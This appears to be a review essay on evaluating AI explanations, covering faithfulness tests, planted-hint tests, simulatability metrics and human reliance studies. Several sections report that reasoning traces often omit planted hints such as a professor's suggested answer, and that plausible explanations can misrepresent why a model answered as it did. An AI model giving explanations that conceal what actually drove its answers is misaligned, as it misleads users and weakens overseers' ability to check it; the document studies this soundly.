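# Measuring AI explanations by the beliefs readers form

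## What AI explanations are and what can be measured about them

An AI explanation is any text or display that comes with an AI system's answer as the reason for it. A chatbot that recommends a drug may add two sentences on why. A program that reads mammograms may color the patch of tissue that most affected its result. Modern systems compute their answers using an enormous number of numerical weights, which nobody can read as reasons. Doctors, judges and loan officers still have to decide whether to act on those answers, and explainable AI, the field that builds and studies explanations, grew out of this difficulty. An explanation should help them decide, but researchers disagree about how to tell whether it does. Some score the explanation as a piece of text, while others show it to people and record what those people then predict, believe or do.

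### Kinds of explanation

Highlights are the simplest kind of explanation. A feature attribution method gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the answer, and the display colors the parts with the highest numbers. For a text, one method is to delete a word, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. Another is to fit a small, readable model that imitates the large one near a single input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known medical example in which a model predicts flu, and the display marks sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The numbers can also describe a model as a whole. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, a global method gives age one fixed importance, while a local method gives it a different importance for each patient.

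A rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences. Unlike a highlight, it can mention things that are not in the input. A rationale written by the model that gave the answer is called a self-explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, divides self-explaining systems into those that answer first and then write a rationale, those that write a rationale and draw the answer from it, and those that learn to produce both together. A rationale written after the answer cannot have shaped it, and one written before may not have either, since a model can write out steps toward a conclusion it would have reached without them.

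A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Researchers first had models write step-by-step text to make them more accurate at arithmetic and other multi-step problems; its use as an explanation was secondary. Many users never see the original trace. For example, Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that its Claude models return a summary of their thinking, never the raw chain of thought.

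In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave readers several of these texts to read. Their materials show that an explanation can be far removed from the computation behind the answer. DeepSeek R1 answered hard entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and GPT-4o-mini summarized R1's traces. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote justifications for R1's answers, as well as two-sided explanations that argue both for and against them.

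Bare evidence, such as a list of search results, does not count as an explanation. The distinction matters in practice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people who checked facts with an AI assistant followed it too readily when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quotations.

### From model to text to belief to decision

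An explanation is one step in a chain. The model computes an answer, a text about that answer reaches a reader, and the reader forms a belief about the answer or the system and then acts. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues described an early version of this chain in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They hypothesized that good explanations give users a good mental model of the system, meaning an understanding of how it works and where it fails, and that this mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Testing the hypothesis requires a separate measure at each step, because any step can fail. Hoffman and colleagues also held that being an explanation is "not a property of statements, it is an interaction", so a text that explains a scan to a radiologist may not explain it to the patient.

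In an invented example, a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. The chatbot says yes and explains that lisinopril relaxes the blood vessels, ibuprofen acts on inflammation, and drugs that work on different systems do not interfere with each other. The answer is wrong because regular ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective, and the two drugs together can harm the kidneys. The man finds the explanation sensible and takes the ibuprofen.

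Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people. The explanation here is highly plausible because its sentences are clear and its pharmacology sounds right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, reports that most studies measure plausibility through people's ratings or through comparison with an explanation that a person wrote. It objects to the second method because a single human-written explanation is a poor standard when several explanations would be valid.

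Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. If the chatbot said yes because the man's question sounded hopeful, its explanation about different systems is unfaithful. The same explanation is faithful if the chatbot did go by the rule about different systems, though its answer is just as dangerous to his kidneys. The man cannot tell from his screen which of these happened. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. For instance, they might delete the words that a highlight marks as important and check whether the answer changes.

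A score like that is a text-level metric, because a researcher can compute it from the explanation, the input and the model without observing readers. A reader outcome is anything measured in the person after reading, such as their prediction of what the model will do. If asked what the chatbot would say about naproxen, a close relative of ibuprofen, the man will probably guess that it would say yes. If it does, he has understood the chatbot well, even though he is wrong about the medicines. Simulatability is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers to other inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes its adoption as a shift of focus from internal faithfulness to practical use.

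People's beliefs can change before they act on them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human judgments of how plausible the answers to commonsense questions were. Rationales for an answer raised its average rating and rationales against it lowered it, even though everyone is an expert on common sense. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated the probability that an AI's guess was correct before and after talking with the AI. The average shift toward the guess would take a person who started at 50 percent confidence to about 83 percent. Among participants who had also seen arguments for both possible answers, the average shift would take that person only to about 74 percent.

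The reader then decides whether to act on the AI's answer. The man overrelied on the AI, meaning that he accepted its answer when it was wrong. If he had asked about an occasional paracetamol, heard correctly that it was fine, and gone without because the chatbot's reason sounded clumsy, he would have shown underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring a right answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Its examples include lawyers who filed a brief with six court cases that a language model had made up.

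An explanation that scores well at one link can still fail at the next. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A highlight that marks age as important therefore describes the model correctly, but a doctor who concludes from it that age is related to the disease is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a display that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Users would do better with this display because they would see nicer-looking highlights when the model was right, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model's reasoning.

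### The control group and the wrong answers

A researcher who saw the man take his ibuprofen could not conclude that the rationale misled him, because he might have taken it after a bare "yes". To measure an explanation's effect, a study needs a control group that sees the same answers without the explanation. Haufe and colleagues describe a fuller design that also measures how well people do without the AI and how well the AI does without people. These two baselines let researchers check whether the AI helps and whether the person adds anything to it.

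The study by Palod and colleagues included a control group that saw only the answers. Each group consisted of 25 high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an argument but in most cases not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. People who read the raw traces accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers, the same share as the control group, so the traces do not appear to have caused those mistakes. Trace readers accepted 75 percent of the right answers, compared with 60 percent in the control group. Palod and colleagues write that traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness, which is hard to reconcile with the result for wrong answers.

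The study's four wrong answers are as important as its control group, because with only right answers, the justifications would have looked like an excellent aid. People who read a one-sided justification accepted 74 percent of the right answers, about 14 points more than the answer-only group. They also accepted more of the wrong answers, 58 percent compared with 54 percent. With about a hundred such judgments in each group, that is a difference of about four judgments, and it may be due to chance.

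Overall accuracy is also not enough to judge an explanation. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, a reader who accepts everything scores 95 percent, so an explanation that leads people to accept everything looks harmless. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a milder version of this in panels of three people who judged safety-related questions. For some panels, the AI split each task into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. Panels with this help were right on 64.5 percent of questions, against 62.5 percent for panels without it. But on the questions that the AI alone got wrong, accuracy was 21.8 percent with help and 36.2 percent without, so the gains came from questions the AI already got right. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so they do not prove that the help caused the drop,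 but the average alone would not have shown it. Separate scores for right and wrong cases also help distinguish better discrimination (telling right answers from wrong) from a lower acceptance threshold (accepting more of everything).

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's division

The debate over what to measure took its present shape in 2017, when Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the field largely evaluated its work by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it." They classified evaluation methods by how close they come to real use.

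Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors would make diagnoses using an explanation meant for doctors. The recommended baseline is how well explanations written by humans help with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say how the input would have to change to change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses.

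Experiments with people take time and money, so Doshi-Velez and Kim also accepted formal stand-ins. They thought a stand-in was most appropriate once human experiments had validated it, or when a method was still immature or a human experiment would be unethical. They left open which stand-ins suit which real tasks. In the meantime, they said, a paper's claim should match its evaluation, so a paper that says its method helps doctors should test it on the doctors' task or a similar one. Many of their examples were decision trees and sparse linear models, where the explanation and the model can be the same object. A chatbot's rationale is text separate from the model's computation, so a formal score can be wrong in one more way.

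Most research on explainable AI does not include human studies. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability or interpretability. Only 128 (0.7 percent) included a human study of any kind. A keyword search will miss some studies, but hardly enough to change this conclusion.

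### Scalable oversight and the four views

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. A supervisor may be unable to check such a system's work unaided, and most of the proposed methods have AI systems generate explanations or arguments for what they say and do, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). That paper warns that a person given an answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person there.

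Researchers now advocate four ways to measure AI explanations. Some score the explanation text against the model's computation or against human reasons. Others test whether a reader can predict what the model will do on new inputs. Many studies in human-computer interaction measure readers' decisions by counting how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The fourth approach is to measure whether readers' beliefs are closer to the truth, and whether readers are surer of it, after reading the explanation than before.

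## The case for scoring the explanation text

Text-level metrics need no readers, which makes them cheap and easy to repeat. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used a language model to grade 10,276 explanations for $48.99, or about half a cent each. The scores also do not depend on who the readers are, so two laboratories can compare their models without agreeing on whom to recruit.

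The main argument for scoring the text is Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading. They drew three rules from this. A test of faithfulness should not use people's ratings of the explanation, because those measure plausibility. It also should not use human-written correct answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Finally, it should not use how well people perform with the explanation, because false explanations can also help, like the random highlights in their imagined display. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

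People may also be owed an explanation when no decision depends on it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan because of her postcode, but the bank writes to her that the reason was her income. She has since borrowed elsewhere and will not appeal. The bank has still misled her, even if she finds the letter convincing and it changes nothing she does. Researchers who studied only her decisions would find no harm. They could find it by studying her beliefs, but only if they had already examined the model and learned that it used her postcode.

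### Overlap with human reasons

The simplest text score measures how closely an explanation matches one that a person wrote. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Online workers received each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that justified the label and wrote an explanation using them. In one contradictory pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. Over 6,000 workers took part, and each test pair received three explanations.

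Camburu and colleagues trained a model to label pairs of sentences and explain each label. They scored the explanations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. The model scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 that people got when one human explanation was scored against the other two for the same pair. But when the researchers read the model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs, they found that only about 35 percent were correct among the 80 pairs it had labeled correctly. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task. People word the same reason so differently that even good explanations score low, which leaves little room to tell them from bad ones.

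Newer metrics compare meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how close the two lists are, but they can give credit to blank or meaningless text. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) tested one on medical explanations. A blank explanation scored 0.31 against a reference about morphine for heart attack patients, and a passage of gibberish scored 0.88 against a reference about rib fractures. *LExT* therefore multiplies the similarity score by the share of the explanation's medical terms that also occur in the reference, raised to the power 0.2. The gibberish contains no such terms, so its score drops to zero. However, because the exponent is so small, an explanation that names the wrong drug still keeps 96 percent of its similarity score if its other four medical terms occur in the reference.

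Highlights are easier to compare because they consist of words from the input. The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. One of its scores divides the number of words that both the person and the model marked by the number that either marked. If a person marks "holds a stick" and the model marks "a stick", they share two words out of three, so the score is 0.67. ERASER counts anything above 0.5 as a match.

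This kind of overlap is useful where the right reason is well established, as with a clinical guideline, because developers can use a mismatch to decide where to look. But overlap measures plausibility, and a model can reach its answer by a shortcut and still highlight the words a person would have chosen. DeYoung and colleagues added a separate set of scores for that reason.

### Deletion tests

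If the highlighted words really drove the answer, removing them should make the model less sure of it, and keeping only those words should leave the model about as sure as before. ERASER turns these two expectations into formulas, in which *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full input) − *p*(input without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(full input) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

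Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.40 if the highlighted words are removed, and to 0.85 if only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, so both results are good.

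A highlight that covers the whole review would get a perfect sufficiency of zero and also do very well on comprehensiveness, so the test has to control for length. When a method gives every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the results. They also test random rankings, since deleting any words may disrupt a model's prediction. Repetition is a harder problem. If the review calls the film both "tedious" and "a bore", and the highlight marks only "tedious", the model may stay just as confident after the deletion even though it used the word. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption other researchers have criticized.

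Even so, deletion tests showed a difference in faithfulness that readers would have missed. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, which fits a small readable model around a single input, with attention, the weights a model gives to words as it processes them. Attention came closer to the human highlights on five of the seven datasets, but LIME scored better on comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random words. Anyone choosing between the two by how sensible the highlights looked would often have picked the less faithful one.

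Rationales need a different procedure, because their words may not occur in the input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) builds new inputs from the explanations. In one example, a model's answer was that a sentence about people talking left open whether they were having a chat, and its explanation was that talking does not mean chatting. The researchers then gave the model only the statements that people are talking and that they are having a chat. Its answer was now that the first implied the second, so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. On a dataset of common-sense judgments, up to 40 percent of explanations failed this test.

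Researchers test reasoning traces by altering the text and checking whether the final answer changes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes four such tests devised by Lanham and colleagues: cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake, replacing the whole trace with dots, and rewording it. If the model depends on the trace, the first three edits should change its answer and rewording should not. An answer that stays the same after a mistake is inserted is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have worked out the same steps again from the question.

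### Planted hints

In a hint test, the researcher plants the influence on the model, so it is known beforehand, unlike in a deletion test. Atanasova and colleagues inserted words into an input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether its explanation mentioned them. When they changed "a tall person in a suit" to "a tall person in a blue suit", the model switched its answer from neutral to contradiction, because the man in the first sentence wore black. Its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of the suit's color.

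*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the version that researchers now use for reasoning traces. They first record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Then they ask again with a hint in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose. They keep only the cases where the model switches to B. A trace counts as faithful if it mentions the hint, and the score is the share of faithful traces. With three small models and three kinds of hint, at least 80 percent of the traces left the hint out.

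This is the best evidence for scoring texts against models. The researchers know that a professor's opinion influenced the argument for B because they inserted that opinion themselves, but someone who read only the finished trace would see an ordinary argument and have no reason to suspect the influence.

Scoring the text still requires deciding what counts as mentioning the hint, and Young found that this decision changes the results. Young examined 10,276 traces from 12 models, all cases where a hint had changed the answer. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4 percent of them. When three language models voted on the traces that the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 percent. It was 69.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 was told to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The patterns and vote differed most from Sonnet on hints that pass on someone's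 opinion, at 97.3 percent versus 53.9 percent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by patterns and vote but seventh by Sonnet.

Most of this disagreement comes from definitions. In its trace, a model may mention that the professor favors B and then argue for B purely from chemistry. It has mentioned the hint without presenting it as a reason. That is enough for a supervisor who wants to know that the hint was there, but not for one who wants to know why the model chose B. Young recommends reporting the range of results from several graders, since published figures from different graders are not comparable.

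Zaman and Srivastava object to the test itself. They argue that a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20 percent of the time, so those traces did affect some answers. They also generated many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. With the professor hint and batches of 16, the chance reached nearly 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. Larger batches made little difference when the hint was a hidden tag or a pattern of black squares.

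The reply is only partly convincing. If each trace had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, a batch of 16 would contain at least one mention about 89 percent of the time, but a user who sees a single trace would usually not learn of the hint. A trace can also contribute to the answer while misleading people about the answer's source. Zaman and Srivastava do establish the narrower point that omitting the hint does not make the rest of the trace false.

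### Grading by a language model

Young's Sonnet grader answered one yes-or-no question about each trace. With a rubric, a language model can grade several qualities at once. The researcher gives it a prompt containing the criteria, a scale, the case and the explanation. This works on free text, where word overlap is a poor measure of quality. The criteria need not refer to any reader's reaction, and might cover whether the explanation contains a factual error or whether its conclusion follows.

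Models can also help compute a score without grading the explanation directly. In LExT, a large language model reads an explanation and writes the question it appears to answer, and the metric compares this with the real question. In one example, a model answered a doctor's question about giving a patient an opioid for pain with "I am a digital assistant for healthcare professionals" and an offer to help with medical issues. That reply scored 0.75 on accuracy because it used medical vocabulary, but only 0.39 on this relevance check.

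Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, compared model graders with 38 people, mostly researchers and students. The participants used a flower's measurements to decide which of two iris species it was. They saw LIME's importance numbers, examples of similar flowers, or no explanation. They also rated five statements, such as that the explanation was useful or that they trusted it. GPT-4o and a smaller model, Mistral-7.2B, each did the same 38 times.

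All three kinds of grader rated having an explanation clearly above having none. On LIME's explanations, GPT-4o's ratings did not differ significantly from people's on any of the five statements, although a sample of 38 can miss moderate differences. On the similar flowers, the two sets of ratings differed on four of the five. People named the species more accurately with an explanation than without one, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not change significantly, so it did not show which explanations helped. Wang and colleagues concluded that such models were not yet ready to replace human judges.

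Both models are old by now, and newer ones may match people better. But this comparison need not matter much to a supporter of text scores. Ratings of statements such as "I trust this explanation" record a reader's reaction, so a model that imitated people accurately would measure plausibility. Model graders suit the text-based view better when the rubric contains a question with a checkable answer, such as whether a trace presents the professor's opinion as a reason.

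### Scores that disagree

The main difficulty for this view is that different faithfulness tests often produce conflicting results for the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 language models. For LLaMA 2-7b on the e-SNLI task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1 percent on a hint test to 65 percent on an inserted-word test. Results for GPT-2, an old and weak model, show how this can happen. It gave the same answer whatever the researchers did to its input or trace, so on e-SNLI it scored 100 percent on the hint and rewording tests, where an unchanged answer is a pass, and zero on the tests that cut, replaced or corrupted the trace.

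Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A faithful model must be self-consistent, but an unfaithful one can be too. Their own metric, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They say this is closer to the model's workings but still measures consistency.

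Tests could give different faithfulness scores and still track the same quality, as two badly adjusted thermometers both rise on a hot day. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined this with a framework called FaithMATE, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. For each question, a model wrote 40 reasoning traces, which the researchers ranked with one faithfulness metric. They then trained the model toward the highest-ranked trace and, in half of the runs, also away from the lowest-ranked one, and scored the trained model on every metric. They left out hint tests, partly because of Young's results.

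They trained on the four tests that damage the trace and on an unlearning test. In the unlearning test, the researcher retrains the model to forget what one step of its trace says, then checks whether the model's answer changes. CC-SHAP took too long to compute for training, so they used it only for scoring. The table shows how often training on one metric improved another.

| Trained on | Scored on | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
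|---|---|---|---|
| One trace-damaging test | The other three | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| One trace-damaging test | Unlearning test | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Unlearning test | Trace-damaging tests and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |

If the metrics were unrelated, about half the cases would improve by chance, so the first row shows only weak agreement among tests that researchers often treat as interchangeable. After training on the inserted-mistake test, models even did worse on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to react to changes in its trace may also react to harmless rewording.

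The researchers recommend the unlearning test as the more reliable training target, but their results give this little support. Training on it improved the other metrics in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training on the others improved it in 40 of 48 (83%). The first figure excludes one LogiQA run that went badly, and including that run lowers it to 48 of 60 (80%). The unlearning test is also slow. It takes about 20 minutes per explanation on a high-end processor, while cutting a trace short takes a twentieth of a second.

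Sun and colleagues also looked at which traces had improved most. Eight improved greatly on the inserted-mistake test alone, and in those cases training had mainly removed repetition. In another case, the model had to choose which wheel would stop a car soonest, and it wrongly chose the one with wet brake pads. Its original trace had argued for dry pads, which was not one of the options. After training, the trace claimed that water acts as a bonding agent and increases friction. Its score on the cut-short test rose from 0.19 to 0.92 because the reasoning, though false, now supported the answer. A faithfulness score is supposed to rise in such a case, but a driver who read the new trace would be worse off.

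### Combining imperfect scores

Defenders of text scores reply that no single score has to be right. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail some strict test, since an explanation simplifies the computation it describes. They wanted faithfulness measured by degree, so that a researcher could call a method faithful enough for a certain task or kind of input. Several imperfect tests can support such a judgment if they fail in different ways. Atanasova and colleagues also argue for diverse tests, since their two tests gave different results on the same datasets. Some researchers would add simulatability as another test of faithfulness.

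There is some evidence that combining metrics helps. Sun and colleagues merged pairs of models trained on different metrics. With Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, they merged a version trained on the cut-short test with one trained on the dots test. The merged model scored 0.38 on the cut-short test, up from 0.12 for the original model, and 0.23 on the inserted-mistake test, up from 0.10, though neither version had trained on that test. Its result on the rewording test was slightly worse than the original model's.

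Combining the scores themselves into one number is riskier. LExT does this with plausibility and faithfulness. In one example, a model's explanation of whether young patients should receive kidneys from elderly donors scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness, giving an overall score of 0.61, their harmonic mean. An explanation that scored 0.61 on both would get the same total, but the kidney explanation is more dangerous because it is much more convincing than it is faithful. Averaging reduces random errors, but it cannot settle a difference in definitions like the one between Young's graders. ERASER avoids the problem by reporting its scores side by side without favoring any.

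Even with separate scores, a developer must decide which matters most when they conflict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard for faithfulness exists, because nobody knows a model's true reasoning. As a partial remedy, they mention editing a model so that researchers know which of two traces is faithful and can check whether a metric ranks that one higher. Researchers could also check which scores predict how well people do with an explanation, but that would still require readers.

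## The case for testing whether readers can predict the model

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, but anyone who can run the model can check how it answers a new question, so researchers can test explanations against its answers. A reader who understands why the model gave an answer should be able to predict its answer when the question changes slightly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation this way. The language model Gemma-3-27B often answered that a line of code returned whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the names of the code's two settings, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the settings "a" and "b".

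Prediction is also useful in its own right. A hospital cannot run a diagnostic model on every future patient before buying it, so its doctors need some idea of which differences between patients will change the model's answer.

### The first controlled tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task is too easy if the explanation contains the output, as LIME's display does when it includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore tested people on inputs other than the ones explained. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output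 for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the data so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Without this step, people could do well by giving the true answer every time and ignoring the model.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME raised participants' accuracy at predicting the models by 11 points on the census data, and a method that showed the most similar known example raised it by almost 10 points on the counterfactual test. None of the other gains was statistically significant. These two gains are weak evidence because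 they came from 20 overlapping comparisons, about one of which would be expected to reach significance by chance.

People also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

One failure shows how a sensible explanation can be useless for prediction. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method's explanation was that the single word "bittersweet" made a positive prediction very likely. An edited version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model classified it as negative. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so readers could not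 use it to predict this change.

### Precision and generality

Many rationales also give away the model's answer by restating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) corrected the score for this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead had readers predict the model's answers to new questions, as Hase and Bansal had done with highlights and similar displays.

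In the paper's main example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. It explained that most Moroccans are Muslim, that pork is therefore uncommon in Morocco, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to also say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave readers a false idea of how the model would answer a related question.

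To test many explanations, Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each one. Human readers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up. They used their own common sense for anything the explanation left out, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can. The researchers dropped follow-ups for which the explanation implied no answer, and computed two scores from the rest:

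precision = share of follow-ups on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of follow-ups

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. The follow-up questions are whether sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly, and a reader expects the model to say yes to each. If it says yes only for sparrows, precision is 1/3. If the three pairs of questions have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.6 and generality is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A rule about eagles alone might be perfectly precise but score low on generality, because it would cover only questions that closely resemble one another.

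On yes-or-no factual questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 percent. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39, so noise in the ratings cannot explain this result. Developers who train a model to write explanations people like should not expect those explanations to make the model more predictable.

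However, Chen and colleagues had no control group for their precision figures, so we don't know how often people would have predicted the model correctly without an explanation. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and someone who knows the facts could do much better if the model is fairly accurate. In a separate check, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. So precision depends on what the explanation contains, but the check did not measure how much a normal explanation adds.

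The same gap affects an extension to longer texts. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into pieces of information. If GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event and a quotation, annotators checked whether its summary of another article included both. Precision, the share of these pieces that appeared, was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. One reason may be that a small detail can change medical advice completely. Someone with chest pain during exercise may be told to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started a high-caffeine supplement, they may be told to stop taking it.

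The medical explanations were also harder to split up. The model split 57 percent of them correctly, compared with 96 percent of the news explanations. The high news score is less impressive because most people would expect a summary to mention the key event even without reading an explanation.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supplied the missing baseline. In their test, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question. It makes this prediction once without the model's explanation and once with it. The simplest measure of the explanation's value is the difference in accuracy, but a predictor that is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 points. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) therefore divides the improvement by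 the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.825, the improvement is 0.075 out of a possible 0.25, so NSG is 0.30. The explanation removed a net 30 percent of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

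Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas about car crashes. For most datasets, they paired real records that differed in at most two features, such as two patients who differed only in age and blood pressure. Using real records avoided the odd or impossible cases that artificial edits can create. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models, and no people, made the predictions, so the results show how explanations affect another model's predictions, which may differ from how they affect a person's.

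Explanations from all 18 models raised prediction accuracy by 4 to 11 points, for an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. Averaged across models, NSG was highest for diabetes, at 43 percent, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6 percent. Even a perfect explanation could not have reached 100 percent, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored 78 percent. The measured score was 36 percent, so its explanations still left much out.

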